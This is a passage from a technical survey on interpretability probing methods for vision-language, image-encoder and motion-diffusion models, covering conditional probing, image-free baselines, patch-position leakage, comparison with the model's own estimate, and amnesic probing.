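*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a way to define what a probe measures. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of readouts, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty about a property $Y$ that remains after the best readout in the family has seen the activations $R$ is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](Y)\right],$$

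and the usable information is the reduction in uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R).$$

Without any limit on the readouts, this equals ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a picture shows two lamps, each on or off with equal probability, and an early layer encodes each lamp as 0 or 1. The probe's task is to predict whether exactly one lamp is on. No linear readout can do better than assigning each answer a probability of 50%, so the usable information is 0 bits. For a small network, which can compute the answer, it is 1 bit. If a later layer computes the answer and stores it as a single number, the usable information is 1 bit for a linear readout too. The mutual information is 1 bit in both layers, and only the ease of reading it changes, as with Alain and Bengio's lion photograph and hex dump.

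A probe's score also needs a baseline, and researchers usually subtract one score from the other. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, showed how this can go wrong when the baseline and the layer contain different information. Their method gives the probe both the baseline $B$ and the activations $h$, and measures the improvement over the baseline alone:

$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0]).$$

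For example, suppose the wording of a yes-or-no question settles the answer in 80% of cases and gives no hint in the other 20%. Suppose also that a layer encodes the answer only in that 20%.

| Input to the probe | Cases it can settle | Correct guesses in the rest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 80% | 10% | 90% |
| Layer | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Both | 100% | – | 100% |

Simple subtraction gives 60 − 90 = −30 points, as if the layer were useless. Conditional probing gives 100 − 90 = 10 points, which is what the layer adds.

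In the language model RoBERTa, part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information already available from each word's input vector faded, while information from context lasted much longer.

### Answers that need no picture

A probe inside a VLM's language model can read the question as well as the image, so the question's wording alone is an important baseline. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six visual benchmarks. Four models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average and often described images they had never received.

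Part of the remaining accuracy is luck. A model that answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly with the picture, and guesses at random without it, keeps 50/80, or 63%, of its accuracy. But luck can't explain another of their results. They trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the frontier models they tested, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

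Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of this behaviour in the activations of VLMs that did receive the picture. Since nobody can see from an answer whether the model relied on the picture, they compared two responses to each question:

- If the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the picture, they labelled the response with the picture "mirage-like".
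- If the model said without the picture that it was unsure or couldn't answer, they labelled the response "non-mirage-like".
- They left out the remaining cases.

These labels are an imperfect measure of whether a model used the X-ray. A model that can guess correctly without the X-ray might still examine it when it is provided, and the response would count as mirage-like.

To prevent probes from using the topic of the question, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. Sometimes the rewording was enough to change the label. They then had a pair of responses about the same picture and nearly the same question, but with different labels. They trained one set of probes on such pairs and another on mixed examples, using questions from three benchmarks. As a baseline, they trained a simple classifier on the words and two-word phrases in the responses. The accuracies on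 all three benchmarks together were, in per cent:

| Model | Training examples | Linear probe | Word classifier | Probe on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | pairs | 72.2 | 64.9 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | pairs | 61.2 | 52.2 | 77.4 |
| Ovis2.5-2B | mixed | 71.4 | 75.7 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | mixed | 59.0 | 72.8 | 84.4 |

With mixed examples, the word classifier beat the linear probe, so the probe may have learned little beyond the wording. The probe was 7 to 9 points ahead with pairs. Ben-Levi and colleagues write that linear probes trained on pairs beat the word classifier for every model, benchmark and part of the network. In their results, however, the word classifier beat the probe by 66.7% to 63.3% on one benchmark for which Ovis had only 18 paired examples.

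A probe's lead over a word classifier is weak evidence that the probe detects something deeper than wording. The classifier uses only which words occur, while the probe usually uses the language model's activations averaged over the whole response. A fairer baseline would use the activations of a text-only model given the same response. Conditional probing could then measure what the VLM's activations add to that baseline.

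The probe in the last column reads the difference between the activations with and without the picture, and its label depends on what the model does without the picture. If the activations without the picture include the model's response, as the method seems to imply, the probe only has to detect a phrase like "I can't see an image". Its high accuracy would then be weak evidence of how the model answers when it has the picture.

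For the attention heads, the researchers reported the highest test accuracy among all heads and layers. Picking the best of so many probes can make a useless one look accurate. On a test of 100 balanced examples, useless probes average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. If their errors are independent, the best of 30 will score about 60% on average, and the best of 1,000 about 66%. For Qwen on radiology questions, the linear probe's accuracy rose from 72% on the residual stream to 81% at the best attention site. Averaging over three splits of the data reduces the effect of luck, but some of the gain may still come from the search. Shahgir and colleagues' best-layer readouts and Liu and colleagues' best attention values carry the same risk.

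Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that in some mirages the model answers from the text alone, while in others it builds a false picture internally. They measured how much the question raises the log probability of the right answer, compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?". For Ovis, the question raised it by an average of 1.20 on college-level questions but lowered it by 0.41 on radiology questions, where the probes also did best. They infer that the radiology mirages mostly involve false pictures. But college-level and radiology questions differ in many other ways, and separate probes trained on questions that do and don't seem to need the picture reached only 58% to 61% accuracy.

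### Patches that give away the location

A probe on the vision encoder can't use the question, but the experimenter may give it another clue. Many studies average the patches that cover an object and train a probe on the result. *Sparse Groundings*, a 2026 benchmark from the machine-learning conference ICML, tests such probes with three readouts that use the same number of patches:

1. the patches that cover the object;
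2. the patches at the same locations in a blank picture;
3. background patches from the picture that contains the object.

In one test, the probe had to say which cell of a 7-by-7 grid contained the object. With SigLIP 2, it scored 0.991 on the object's patches and 0.998 on the blank picture, where guessing would give about 0.02. The blank picture contains no object, so the probe must have read the location of the chosen patches. Encoders add position information to every patch, so the experimenter supplied the answer by choosing the patches. The probe scored at least 0.978 on the blank picture for all eight representations, which came from six encoders and two sparse autoencoders.

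A readout from hand-picked patches can't test whether SigLIP 2 encodes where objects are, so this doesn't show that it fails to. A fairer probe would read all the patches, so that it has to locate the object itself. Theodoridis and colleagues' blinker probe comes close, because it always averages the same left and right parts of the picture.

In the background readout, the probe could recover the object's identity and attributes from patches that didn't show it, on every encoder. Through attention, a patch of plain grey canvas can come to encode the object beside it. Finding "dog" in a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch shows a dog. In ordinary photographs, the scene can also hint at the object, as water does for boats. On these photographs, probing the object's own patches still beat the strongest control for every encoder except MAE, five of the six.

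Scoring can also penalise a probe that relies on the surroundings. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* uses pairs of pictures with different correct answers, and gives credit only if the probe gets both right. If only the target's colour changes from red to blue, a probe that uses only the surroundings will give the same answer twice, so it would score 50% on single pictures but 0% on pairs.

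### A layer compared with the model's own estimate

Comparing a probe with a model's output can also be unfair when the output is read with a weaker method. Esmati and colleagues (2026) concluded that video diffusion models "know more than they show", because probes could detect physical plausibility inside models whose videos broke the laws of physics. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) looked for the same gap in models that turn a sentence into human movement. These models output the positions of a body's joints, so a program can use them to calculate whether the body is balanced, whether its feet are off the ground and how fast it falls.

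At each denoising step, the model computes an estimate $\hat x_0$ of the finished motion from its activations $a$ and the noisy input $x_t$. By the data processing inequality, the estimate can't contain information about the final motion's physics, $y$, that its ingredients lack. In MDM, one of the two models tested, this means

$$I(y; \hat x_0) \le I(y; a, x_t).$$

In this sense, every such model knows at least as much as it shows. Ghorbani therefore asked what a layer adds to an equally flexible readout of the estimate:

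$$\text{gain} = R^2(\hat x_0, a) - R^2(\hat x_0).$$

This is conditional probing with the model's own estimate as the baseline. For each version of the models, Ghorbani generated 3,000 motions from 250 prompts, and nearly as many from prompts about jumping. Ghorbani used ridge regressions and small neural networks as readouts, tuned them the same way for every input, and tested them on new prompts. The table shows the results for the 50-step version of MDM, one fifth of the way through denoising. The balance and fall-rate scores are $R^2$. For feet off the ground, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

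| Property of the final motion | Calculated directly from the estimate | Linear probe on a layer | Tuned readout of the layer | Tuned readout of the estimate | Tuned readout of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 0.784 | 0.850 | 0.863 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Feet off the ground | 0.876 | 0.977 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| Fall rate in jumps | 0.152 | 0.374 | 0.427 | 0.351 | 0.428 |

With equal tuning, the estimate contained everything the layer's readout could find about balance and feet off the ground, although the first two columns of scores make all three properties look partly hidden. The readout found more only for the fall rate, with a gain of 0.077. This gain shrank to 0.043 at 40% of denoising and to less than 0.02 by 60%. It was about as large in MDM's 1,000-step version, but in the other model, MotionDiffuse, it was only 0.025 and disappeared in one of two repeat analyses.

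A gain of zero could also mean that the method is too insensitive to detect a small gain. To check, Ghorbani added an artificial signal to the layer. The signal should have raised $R^2$ for balance by only 0.005, and the method detected it. The method was less sensitive for whether a body floats or falls, and could have missed a gain below 0.01.

The readout of the estimate had one advantage because it also received physical quantities calculated from the estimate. Without them, it only tied with the layer's readout on MDM, which is still little sign of hidden knowledge about balance.

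The amount of training data also mattered. With only 25 training prompts, the direct calculation of balance scored 0.783, the tuned readout of the estimate scored 0.757, and the tuned readout of the layer scored 0.617. With about 200 prompts, both tuned readouts beat the calculation. A layer can therefore seem less informative than the output when the dataset is small, and more informative when the readout of the output is untrained.

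Ghorbani also checked the claim that Wan 2.1, a video generator, creates information about plausibility that its compressed input lacks. The claim was based on a linear probe that did no better than chance when the input was averaged over time and space. Averaging can hide an object that flickers. If a feature is 1, 1, 1, 1 in one video and 2, 0, 2, 0 in another, the average is 1 in both, but the absolute changes between frames add up to 0 and 6. On 360 videos from IntPhys, linear readouts of the input picked the plausible video in 50% to 54% of pairs. Adding the absolute changes in each part of the picture raised this to 80%. The information was therefore already in the input, and the generator may only make it easier to read.

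### Testing whether the model uses the information

None of these controls shows whether the model uses what the probe finds. Amnesic probing tests this by deleting the property from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If a linear probe reads a single direction $w$, the deletion is

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

after which the probe gives every picture the same score.

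If deleting what a probe reads doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may still have been using the property. Suppose a model encodes a dog as $h = (3, 3)$ and a cat as $(-3, -3)$, and answers "dog" when the two numbers add up to more than zero. A probe that reads only the first number identifies the animal perfectly. Deleting that number leaves $(0, 3)$ for the dog, and the model still answers "dog" because the second number carries the same information. Image encoders probably contain such copies, since *Sparse Groundings* found object identity even in background patches.

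If the behaviour changes, the edit may have had an effect that the model's ordinary activations never have. A large edit can move the activations far outside their usual range. A comparison with random directions, like the one El-Shangiti and colleagues made when they steered counts, doesn't rule this out.

An intervention is more convincing when the exact size of the change can be predicted, as with hiding stones in Pang and colleagues' small counting model. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce a change of exactly that size. Replacing all the activations, as in the blue banana experiment, is less specific because it doesn't show which part of them carries the colour.

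### The controls applied to the main experiments

In the table, "equally trained output" means that the model's answer, or a readout of its output, received training comparable to the probe's. Claiming only that the information is decodable doesn't require a causal test.

| Experiment | Probe learning the task itself | Other cues | Equally trained output | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching dots (Fu and colleagues) | Not needed (no training) | Lacked (no blank pictures for the readout) | Not needed (no labels) | Not needed |
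| Finger angles (Shkolnikov) | Partly passed (shuffled labels) | Partly passed (raw pixels failed) | Closed most of the gap (LoRA) | Not needed |
| Counting shapes (El-Shangiti and colleagues) | Partly passed (linear probe matched a network) | Lacked (crowding) | Lacked | Partly passed (no steering to wrong counts) |
| Pedestrians (Theodoridis and colleagues) | Partly passed (linear probe, new town) | Passed (otherwise identical scenes) | Lacked | Passed for presence, failed for direction |
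| Impossible events (Garrido and colleagues) | Not needed (no training) | Passed (matched videos) | Not needed (no labels) | Not needed |
| Objects in Stable Diffusion (Chen and colleagues) | Passed (random weights) | Partly passed (linear probe on the autoencoder) | Lacked | Passed |
| Actions in Veo 3 (King and colleagues) | Lacked | Partly passed (uninformative text) | Lacked | Lacked |

Passing a control on constructed pictures doesn't guarantee that a probe works elsewhere, as Zhou's probe for workers near excavators showed.

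In the dot-matching task, both pictures show the same scene, so the correct dot may often be in roughly the same place in each, and the patch vectors encode position. An easy control, which is missing, would be to run the cosine comparison on blank pictures with the dots in the same places and measure how often position alone is enough to find the correct dot. Position is a less likely explanation for Fu and colleagues' results on art style, because the Gram matrix doesn't record where each patch is.
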